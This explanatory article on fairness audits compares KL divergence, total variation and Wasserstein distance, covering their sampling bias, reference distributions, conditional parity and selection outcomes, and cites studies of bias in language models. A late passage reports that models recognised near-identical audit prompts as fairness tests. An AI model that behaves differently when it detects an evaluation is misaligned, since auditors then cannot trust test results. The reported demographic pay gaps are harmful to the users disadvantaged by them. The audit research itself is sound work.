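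For KL divergence, an auditor can subtract the bias given by the formula. In the earlier example of women who get a 4 instead of a 5, the true KL divergence with women first is 0.052. A sample of 50 women and 1,000 men gives about 0.095 on average, and subtracting the bias of 0.042 leaves 0.053.

Subtracting the average for identical groups works less well for total variation. The true value is 0.1 and the sample average is about 0.17, so subtracting the identical-group average of 0.116 leaves less than 0.06. When a real gap is larger than the noise, chance is about as likely to shrink it as to widen it. The bias is therefore smaller than for identical groups, and subtracting the full amount understates the real disparity.

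### When there are many possible outcomes

The measures differ much more when there are thousands of possible outcomes, as with words or detailed scores. Suppose a model gives scores from 0 to 100 in steps of 0.01, all equally likely, and treats both groups identically. With 1,000 people in each group, the total variation between the observed scores averages about 0.91, because few people in one group share an exact score with anyone in the other. KL divergence is almost certain to be infinite, while W1 is only about 1.4 points.

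Statisticians compare the measures by how the required sample grows with the number of outcomes, k. The plug-in estimate of total variation needs a sample roughly proportional to k. *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under $\ell_1$ Loss* (2014) reports that the best possible method needs a sample proportional to only k / ln k. *Minimax Estimation of the $L_1$ Distance* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017) reports that the best estimator with n samples performs about as well as the plug-in estimate with n · ln n. With 1,000 samples, the best estimator therefore performs about as well as the plug-in estimate with nearly 7,000.

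KL divergence is harder to estimate. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) finds that the plug-in estimate needs more samples from each group than there are possible outcomes. Han, Jiao and Weissman (2016), in *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions*, prove that no method can guarantee a bound on the average error that holds for all pairs of distributions, even with just two outcomes. Whether an outcome's true rate is one in a billion or one in a trillion, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly not include it, but the KL divergence can be very different in the two cases.

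Estimating the KL divergence becomes possible if the auditor can assume that no outcome is more than u times as likely in the first group as in the second. With k possible outcomes, the plug-in estimate then needs a sample proportional to k from the first group and to k · u from the second. It also requires replacing any zero in the second group with the share of a single observation. The best method reduces both sample sizes by a factor of about ln k. This reduction matters for a vocabulary of 50,000 words, but with five ratings and a large sample, the plug-in estimate is already about as good as any.

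W1 avoids this problem when each output is a single score. Del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2018), in *A Central Limit Theorem for $L_p$ transportation cost*, review results showing that W1's sampling error then shrinks with the square root of the sample size, however many different scores there are. Quadrupling the sample halves the error. But when each output is a point in three or more dimensions, the error can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions. At that rate, halving the error in ten dimensions takes about 1,000 times as much data. An auditor who converts texts into lists of hundreds of numbers and calculates W1 between them can't expect a reliable answer from a few thousand texts.

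In very large audits, the problem is instead storing and processing all the outputs. Basu and Chanda (2025), in *Sublinear Algorithms for Estimating Wasserstein and TV Distances*, sort scores into narrow buckets as they arrive and keep approximate counts for a limited number of buckets. Memory use grows roughly with the square root of the sample size for W1 and with its cube root for total variation. Halving the guaranteed error takes about four times as many samples for W1 and eight times as many for total variation.

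Basu and Chanda tested the W1 method on 416,625 US census records, about half from men and half from women. One model predicted income and another predicted whether it exceeded $40,000. The estimated distance between men's and women's predictions came within 10 percent of the exact figure with 12,500 buckets for the first model and 750 for the second. The exact figure came from the same records, so the test shows that the method saves memory, not that an auditor can use data from fewer people.

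### Showing that groups are close

In most tests, the system passes unless the auditor finds evidence of a difference, so small samples favour the company. Del Barrio and colleagues instead have the auditor choose a tolerance in advance and pass the system only if the data show that the Wasserstein distance is below it.

The test relies on a central limit theorem. When the two distributions differ and the scores meet certain smoothness conditions, the estimated distance, raised to a suitable power, approximately follows a bell curve around the true value. The auditor can estimate the width of that curve from the data and use it to calculate a confidence interval. The theorem covers versions such as W2 but not W1, although the test also worked for W1 in simulations. The theorem requires scores without gaps, which rules out a five-point rating.

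In one simulation, the tolerance was one standard deviation. With 50 people in each group, a system with a true distance of 0.5 standard deviations passed the W1 test 83 percent of the time, while a system at 0.9 passed only 15 percent of the time. With 2,000 people in each group, the system at 0.9 passed 94 percent of the time. A system exactly at the tolerance passed about 6 percent of the time with 50 people in each group, close to the intended 5 percent.

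Choosing the tolerance is difficult. Del Barrio and colleagues gradually moved men's and women's scores closer together on the Adult data, and the impact ratio reached 0.8 when the squared W2 fell below 0.00225 (a W2 of about 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1). That figure applies to one model and one dataset, so an auditor working with a different model or dataset would have to repeat the exercise.

The test in *A Statistical Test for Probabilistic Fairness* (Taskesen, Blanchet and colleagues, 2020) uses the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the data would have to move before the model met a fairness condition. In the main version, the condition is that the groups have equal average scores among people whose true outcome was positive. If the model meets this condition, the squared distance multiplied by the sample size approximately follows a scaled chi-square distribution.

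Taskesen and colleagues checked the test on simulated data with a fair model. At the 5 percent level, the test wrongly rejected the model 4 percent of the time with 1,000 people but only 0.7 percent of the time with 100. Only about 30 of those 100 people had a positive outcome, so the test was too cautious with small samples and would probably miss many real disparities. It also compares only averages. They leave a version with a tolerance for future work.

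The simplest safeguard is a minimum sample size, as in the Meta settlement, which set its targets for ads with at least 300 impressions. In the five-rating example with 1,000 men, an auditor who wants the average error in total variation to be below 0.05 needs about 340 women. The auditor should fix the minimum before seeing the results, because otherwise a company could choose one that excludes an embarrassing group. The minimum should also be a number of people rather than a percentage. New York's 2 percent cut-off is 10 people out of 500 but 2,000 out of 100,000.

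Lum and colleagues object that leaving out small groups can marginalise them further. An auditor can still publish the figures for these groups with a confidence interval and say that the sample was too small to support a conclusion, or combine several years of data.

### Noise floors for language models

An auditor can usually generate more replies from a language model for any group, so cost is the main limit on sample size. The harder problem is that replies vary even when the résumé and the name stay the same, as Nghiem and colleagues found. To measure this variation, the auditor can generate two batches of replies for the same group and compute the distance between them. That distance is the noise floor, and a distance between groups is evidence of different treatment only if it is clearly higher. The batches must be the same size as those used to compare groups, because smaller batches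 have a higher floor.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, apply this idea to long replies with a method called FiSCo. They ask a model the same question about several people, changing only a detail such as the name. Another language model splits each reply into claims and checks whether the other replies support them. The similarity of two replies is the share of their claims that the other reply supports. FiSCo then tests whether replies about different groups are less similar on average than replies about the same group.

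With ten replies per group, there are 100 pairs between the groups and 90 within them. The significance test treats these 190 pairs as independent, although they come from only 20 replies. This matters less when the groups are the same size, because an unusual reply then lowers the between-group and within-group averages by the same amount, so its effect largely cancels. Shuffling the 20 replies between the groups would still be a way to avoid the assumption.

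Xu and colleagues tested FiSCo on 82 questions for which they knew whether two sets of replies described the same kind of person. FiSCo was right 70 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the next-best method. That is a modest result, because the people described could be as different as a recent graduate and a middle-aged person with ten years of experience.

They then applied FiSCo to nine models. The table shows the share of prompts with a significant difference for five of them.

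| Model | Age | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 19% | 32% | 31% |
| Llama 3 70B | 26% | 13% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 28% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 14% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 13% | 5% | 10% |

Xu and colleagues used a 5 percent significance level, so about 5 percent of prompts should show a difference by chance. The gender result for Claude 3 Sonnet is no higher than that, though most of the other figures are well above it. Xu and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally less biased, but the evidence is mixed. Llama 3 70B did much better than the 8B version on gender and slightly worse on age and race.

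## Whether a distance shows unfair treatment

KL divergence, total variation and W1 measure how much two groups' outputs differ, but even a large and statistically significant distance doesn't show that a system treated anyone unfairly. These measures don't show which group is worse off or distinguish harmful differences from harmless or justified ones. The auditor has to supply that information separately.

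### Which group is worse off

Suppose a lender approves 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women. Total variation is 0.2, W1 is 0.2 if an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, and KL divergence is 0.081 nats. All three figures would be the same if the two approval rates were swapped.

At most other rates, KL divergence changes when the order of the groups is swapped, but the change doesn't indicate which group has the advantage. Putting the more successful group first gives a higher figure for approval rates of 1 and 0.1 percent, but a lower one for rates of 80 and 30 percent. A falling distance is also ambiguous, because a system can reduce it by treating the better-off group worse, as with the levelling down in Meta's ad delivery.

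The remedy is to decide which outcomes are better and keep the sign of the gap. For scores, *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* defines a signed gap at each threshold t:

signed gap = s · ( F_B(t) − F_A(t) )

F_A(t) and F_B(t) are the shares of groups A and B that score t or less. The auditor sets s to 1 if high scores are good, as with a credit score, and to −1 if they are bad, as with a predicted risk of default. A positive gap means the threshold favours group A.

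Adding up the positive and negative gaps separately gives the two parts of W1 mentioned earlier. Subtracting one part from the other gives the difference between the groups' average scores, counted in the favourable direction. If that difference is as large as W1, the same group is behind wherever the groups differ.

With more than two groups, an auditor also needs to know whether the same groups fare worse each time. Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) measured this separately from the size of the gaps in *RupeeBias*. They asked nine language models what starting salary or annual raise Indian technology workers should expect, what counter-offer they should make, and what they should charge for freelance work. The 39,150 prompts, half in English and half in Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), covered 87 identities, including castes, religions, disabilities and urban or rural origin.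 Only the identity changed within each comparison.

The size measure is the absolute difference between two answers, divided by their average. If a model suggests a salary of 900,000 rupees to one user and 1,100,000 to another, the gap is 20 percent, close to the average of 20.2 percent across all nine models. This measure also has no sign, so it doesn't show which user got the higher figure.

To measure consistency, Nair and colleagues ranked the identities for each prompt by the amounts they received and compared the rankings using Kendall's W. W is 1 when every prompt produces the same order and close to 0 when the orders are unrelated.

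The models with the largest gaps had the least consistent order. Sarvam 105B, an Indian model, and DeepSeek V3.2 had average gaps of 37.9 and 32.7 percent and the lowest values of W in both English and Hinglish. Claude Opus 4.7 had an average gap of 12.0 percent and the most consistent order, with a W of 0.274 in English and 0.344 in Hinglish. A user of Sarvam might get a very different answer because of their caste or religion, but it would be hard to predict whether it would be higher or lower. Opus's smaller differences were more likely to disadvantage the same people repeatedly.

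Even Opus's order was far from fixed. With this many prompts, W is close to the average rank correlation between pairs of prompts, so the order for one prompt only weakly predicts the order for another. A large gap with an unstable order could mean that a model reacts to almost any change in the prompt. An auditor could check this by replacing the identity with a harmless detail, such as a hobby, and measuring the gap again.

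W doesn't show who benefits, so Nair and colleagues also reported how far each identity's average was above or below the average for all identities in its category. The patterns differed between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave higher figures to Jains and lower ones to Muslims, Christians and Sikhs, while Opus gave fairly similar figures to all religions shown. Kimi K2.5 gave the highest figures to non-binary people and the lowest to men, whereas Haiku gave lower figures to women and non-binary people.

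### Harmless differences in wording

With text, much of the distance between groups may come from words that nobody would object to. Suppose a model completes "The woman is a" with "mother" 10 percent of the time, "father" 0.1 percent and "nurse" 2 percent. It completes "The man is a" with "father" 10 percent of the time, "mother" 0.1 percent and "nurse" 1 percent. The KL divergence, taking the distribution for the woman first, is 0.46 nats. If we split it into adjusted terms, which are never negative, "mother" and "father" account for 99 percent of the total. "Nurse", the only likely stereotype of the three, contributes 0.004 nats, although the model writes it twice as often for women.

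BehnamGhader and Milios (2022) pointed out in *An Analysis of Social Biases Present in BERT Variants Across Multiple Languages* that a high KL divergence may reflect natural associations rather than prejudice, since words like "mother", "girl" and "she" should be more likely in a sentence about a woman. They studied English, Greek and Persian versions of BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. In one test, which followed Liang and colleagues, they put each group's name into sentences such as "Americans are ___", calculated the KL divergence between the predictions for every pair of groups over the whole vocabulary, and reported the largest value.

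They preferred a variance-based measure called the Categorical Bias score. It starts from a fixed list of words, such as negative adjectives, and calculates how likely the model finds the same sentence with each group's name in it:

CB = average, over templates and listed words, of the variance of ln(sentence probability) across groups

The two measures could give opposite results. For sentences of the form "___ is a ... religion", the English model had the lowest Categorical Bias score of the three models, at 2.83, and the Greek model had the highest, at 63.06. The English model had the highest KL divergence and the Greek model had the lowest.

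The argument about natural associations is sound, but the evidence for the replacement, the Categorical Bias score, is weaker. BehnamGhader and Milios wrote that the score matched the biases in their charts more closely, but the charts show the same sentence probabilities that the score uses, so some agreement was inevitable. The score can also be high for a harmless reason. The model gives a low probability to a sentence containing a rare name, or a name it splits into several pieces, whatever adjective follows. When BehnamGhader and Milios replaced a short list of ethnic groups with more than 100, the Greek model's score for one template rose from 8.79 to 165.82. They tried to correct for how common each name was, but the correction worked badly for rare names and they abandoned it.

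An auditor can instead keep KL divergence and change the list of outcomes. In the example above, merging "mother" and "father" into one outcome lowers the divergence from 0.46 to 0.004 nats, and nearly all of what remains comes from "nurse". The auditor has to judge which words are harmless and should publish the merged list, because merging too many words could remove real stereotypes.

### Equal shares, population shares or workforce shares

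In a representation audit, the result depends on the reference distribution. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (October 2025) estimates how strongly language models associate US occupations with men and women, and calculates how far the same outputs diverge from an equal split and from the actual shares of men and women in each occupation. In the table, "mostly male" occupations have at most 30 percent women and "mostly female" ones have at least 70 percent.

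| Model and occupations | KL from equal shares | KL from the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, mostly male | 0.0004 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mostly female | 0.0007 | 0.108 |
| BERT-base, mostly male | 0.046 | 0.270 |
| BERT-base, mostly female | 0.164 | 0.040 |

Llama has almost no bias when compared with equal shares of men and women, but a clear bias when compared with the workforce. For mostly female occupations, BERT-base is much closer to the workforce than to equal shares. For mostly male occupations, it is even further from the workforce than Llama, which splits the sexes almost equally. This suggests that BERT-base often associated those jobs with women.

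No model can match both the workforce's gender split and an equal split unless the workforce is evenly split. Women make up 21 percent of US software developers, 29 percentage points below an equal share. A model's total variation distances from the two references must therefore add up to at least 0.29, whatever share of women it gives.

The choice of reference also determines what counts as an improvement. In the paper, extra training reduced Llama's overall divergence from the workforce (from 0.123 to 0.057). Because Llama had started from a nearly equal split, the same training necessarily moved it away from equal shares. An auditor who used equal shares as the reference would conclude that the training had introduced a bias.

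The figures also depend on how the researchers measured the associations. They compared how well the model predicted whole sentences containing male and female words, and Llama 3.1 8B was also close to an equal split by that method. But when *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* asked that model to label professions by gender, it found strong associations for most of them. So Llama's low score against equal shares is not good evidence that it would write about male and female engineers equally often.

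The argument for using workforce shares is accuracy, since a model that presents half of all software developers as women could mislead someone who wants to know about the profession. The October 2025 paper also gives the example of health advice, where equal shares would be wrong because the risk of a disease can depend on age or sex. The paper says that real distributions often reflect systemic inequality, and that users should justify using them case by case.

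*Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) argues that equal shares offset historical bias and make underrepresented groups more visible. That is a reasonable aim for fiction, which isn't a factual account of the workforce. Equal shares are harder to defend when there are many groups of very different sizes, because the result depends on how the auditor divides people into categories. Splitting one ethnic category into two, for example, would nearly double those people's combined target.

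In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) make a case for using population shares as the reference. They asked six language models to create a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each, and 77 to 100 percent of the characters were women, depending on the model. Women are 33.0 percent of US chief executives and 49.8 percent of residents, so all six models exceeded both figures and an equal share. For a model at 77 percent, total variation is 0.44 from the share among chief executives and 0.27 from the share in the population.

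They argue that an invented character doesn't stand for any real chief executive, so no single character can be an error. They look instead at who can appear in the role over many outputs. Because the prompt names a country, they use its residents as the reference population and give each resident equal weight. The target is therefore the same for a chief executive as for a nurse. They reject workforce shares because those shares partly result from discrimination and from barriers to education and promotion. They say that even accurate workforce statistics don't show that fiction ought to reproduce them. They would accept workforce shares for a simulation of the labour market or a historical reconstruction.

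This argument assumes that residents of a country have a claim to be represented in stories set there. Zheng and colleagues don't prove this premise, but they state it openly, which gives critics something specific to dispute. A reader who thinks that a story about chief executives should resemble actual chief executives, for example, will reject it. Zheng and colleagues also say that a distance from their target doesn't by itself establish unfairness.

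Equal shares and population shares are almost the same for gender but differ much more for race and religion. Zheng and colleagues compared 51,840 outputs, covering 12 places and six roles, with population targets. The models' average Jensen-Shannon divergences from those targets were 0.508 to 0.606, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers used equal shares as the targets instead, the divergence for a given place and role changed by 0.279 to 0.355 on average, depending on the model. These changes were more than half as large as the original average divergences.

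Other studies don't suggest that models follow any one reference by default. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that models match neither real nor equal shares. For gender, they come closer to the real shares but tend to exaggerate the imbalance. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), which covers 1.5 million invented workers in 41 occupations, also finds that most models produce less gender variation than the real workforce has, but the imbalance is sometimes in the opposite direction. Women are 23 percent of US chefs, while the four models made 59 to 100 percent of their chefs women. The model at 59 percent was 9 points from an equal share and 36 points from the workforce share.

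The reference data may also be rough. To estimate the world's racial composition, Wei and colleagues assigned each country's entire population to one racial group, so they counted everyone in the United States as White. This has little effect on world shares, because the US has only about 4 percent of the world's people, but it would make a reference for the US alone useless.

The right reference can differ between two questions from the same user. Nair and colleagues note that caste is still associated with substantial wage gaps in India, even after controlling for education and experience. A model that forecasts a lower salary for a member of a disadvantaged caste might therefore be accurate. But if the same user asks what counter-offer to make, a lower figure could help perpetuate the gap, so equal treatment is the better standard.

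### Comparing people in similar circumstances

Groups can also differ for reasons that an auditor considers legitimate, such as income in a loan decision. The usual response is to compare people with similar incomes. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the overall figures hide a disparity.

| Income | Men approved | Women approved | Share of male applicants | Share of female applicants |
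|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Medium | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Low | 40% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Overall | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The lender approves half of the male applicants and half of the female applicants, so every distance between the overall distributions of decisions for men and women is zero. But at each income level, women's approval rate is 20 percentage points lower than men's. The overall rates are equal only because the women who applied had higher incomes.

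Approval rates can also differ between groups overall but not at any income level. Suppose the lender approves 80 percent of applicants with high incomes, 50 percent with medium incomes and 20 percent with low incomes, regardless of sex. With the same applicants, it would approve 65 percent of women and 35 percent of men. Total variation is 0.3 overall and zero at every income level.

A system satisfies conditional demographic parity if the groups have the same output distribution at each level of the legitimate factor. To measure departures from this, Ghassemi and colleagues calculate a distance at each level, usually a Wasserstein distance, and combine the results. KL divergence is convenient here because one term in its chain rule is already the average divergence between the groups within each level. In the table, that term is 0.096 nats when men are the first group, with the average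 weighted by the distribution of men's incomes.

The average gap can hide a serious disparity, depending on how the income levels are weighted. The following example adds figures to a case from Ghassemi and colleagues with ten times as many women as men. Of 1,000 women, 900 have high incomes, while 90 of the 100 men have low incomes. The lender treats the sexes equally at high incomes, but at low incomes it approves 50 percent of women and 30 percent of men. Weighting each income level by its number of applicants gives an average gap of only 3.5 percentage points, although 90 percent of the men are at the level where the gap is 20 points. Averaging the men's and women's income distributions first gives low incomes a weight of one half, so the average gap is 10 points. Reporting the largest gap at any level gives 20 points.

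Ghassemi and colleagues let the user choose both the weights and the legitimate factor. The choice of factor matters more, because conditioning on a factor removes any disparity in the factor itself. If an employer pays women less for the same work, a lender who conditions on income will treat the effects of that pay gap as legitimate. If managers give Black employees unfairly low ratings, promotions can satisfy conditional parity given the ratings and still be unfair.

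A deterministic model that doesn't use sex as an input gives the same score to any two people with identical inputs. An auditor who conditions on all the inputs will therefore find no disparity, even if the model relies heavily on a close substitute for sex. Conditioning also allows comparisons only at levels where both groups appear. If no women reach the highest income level, the audit can't compare men and women there.

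Each added factor also makes the samples smaller. In the earlier example with 200 women and 1,000 men whom a tool treats identically, the plug-in KL divergence averages about 0.012. If the auditor splits both groups evenly over five income levels and averages the divergences, the average rises to about 0.06, because each comparison uses a fifth of the data. The auditor could mistake this increase for a disparity that was not visible in the overall figures.

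### Who gets selected

An auditor may care more about who is selected than about the scores. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) tested whether common measures of bias in the scores predict gaps in selection. Ten language models scored résumés for four jobs and scored essays by native and non-native English speakers. Each résumé pool had one candidate from each of eight groups, defined by sex and by race or ethnicity. Each essay pool had ten candidates from each of 11 groups, and ten of those groups were defined by country. Cyberey and colleagues then simulated an employer or examiner who picks a fixed number of the highest-scoring candidates.

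For each group, they compared the bias measure with the gap in selection rates between that group and a reference group, either White men or native speakers. They also did this for qualified candidates alone. The table shows the correlations, where 1 would mean the measure tracks the gap perfectly.

| Measure | Résumés, all | Résumés, qualified | Essays, all | Essays, qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
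| Jensen-Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 |
| W1 | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Gap in average scores | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

W1 and the gap in averages were nearly useless for résumés, but both did well for essays when all candidates counted. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the shape of the score distributions explains the difference. Most résumé scores were bunched towards the top, with a long tail of low ones. The tail can change W1 a lot while barely affecting who comes first. W1 can also be very small when one group always ranks ahead of the other, as with the squeezed credit scores in the earlier example.

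The measure that worked, rank-biserial correlation, uses only the order of the scores. It compares every candidate in group A with every candidate in group B, then takes the share of pairs in which group A's candidate ranks higher minus the share in which group B's does. Its sign shows which group's candidates rank higher more often.

The rank-biserial correlation's success in the table is less surprising than it looks, because the simulated employer also used only the order of the scores. The correlation can still miss differences in selection rates when one group's scores are more spread out. In the earlier example, one group scores 40 or 60 and the other 20 or 80. Each group has the higher score in half of the pairs, so the correlation is zero even though the selection rates differ at many pass marks.

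W1's poor results for résumés are evidence against applying it to raw scores when the decision depends on rank, but they don't rule out every form of Wasserstein distance. Half the rank-biserial correlation equals the gap between the groups' average ranks, with ranks scaled from 0 to 1. When one group is ahead at every cut-off, the size of this gap equals the rank-based W1 that Becker and colleagues recommend. Cyberey and colleagues did not test KL divergence or total variation.

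Using the wrong measure to choose a model could do harm. When Cyberey and colleagues ranked the ten models by fairness in résumé screening, the distances and the gap in averages often ranked models with larger selection gaps above those with smaller gaps. When Gemma 7B screened résumés for financial analyst jobs, every measure except the rank-biserial correlation understated the disadvantage to White women. An auditor who knows how many people an employer will select should simulate the selection and report the selection rates, which can also be checked against the four-fifths rule.

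### Effects of the audit itself

A distance can also reflect how an auditor asked the question. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, investigated a result from an earlier study of charitable aid, in which language models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. If this pattern were general, an auditor could reach either conclusion by choosing the format.

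Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the requests were about job applications, loans and emergency patients, and used names that suggested the person's race and gender. The models gave ratings from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four applications at a time. In the main ranking test, the applications differed in quality to disguise the test's purpose, but each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position on the list given to the model.

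None of the 36 planned demographic comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing, and the reversal did not appear. In hiring, applicants with Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than those with White names, about half the advantage in the aid study. After further data collection, the difference in rankings was 0.008 places. The hiring test ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the one in the aid study, but the tests for loans and emergency patients were not sensitive enough to do so.

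These results don't show that the models are fair. Vohra and Ravikiran compared averages, which can be equal even when results for individual applicants change a lot in no consistent direction, as with the résumé summaries that Nghiem and colleagues studied. Names are also a weak signal of identity. RupeeBias stated identity outright, asked for an amount of money rather than a rating, and found much larger gaps. It used different models and tasks from Vohra and Ravikiran's study, so the two sets of results are compatible.

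The largest estimated effect came from the order of the list. Being first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference. Position seems to matter about as much as demographics, though the estimates are too uncertain to say that it matters more. An auditor who always listed men before women would find a distance between the sexes even if the model ignored gender, and rotating the order prevents this.

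Asking models to compare nearly identical applications caused another problem. When four applications differed only in name, only in a hobby or only in neighbourhood, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89 percent of cases. Equal ranks in such a test are weak evidence of how a model would rank real applicants, whose applications differ.

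Vohra and Ravikiran also found a mistake in one of their own checks, in which they reworded the rating instructions for hiring and reran some of the applications. Their schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the ones paired with White names. With one version of the new wording, Black names averaged 3.01 and White names 3.43, which looked like a serious bias. When they gave every application the same mix of names and repeated the test, the averages were 3.23 for Black names and 3.17 for White names.
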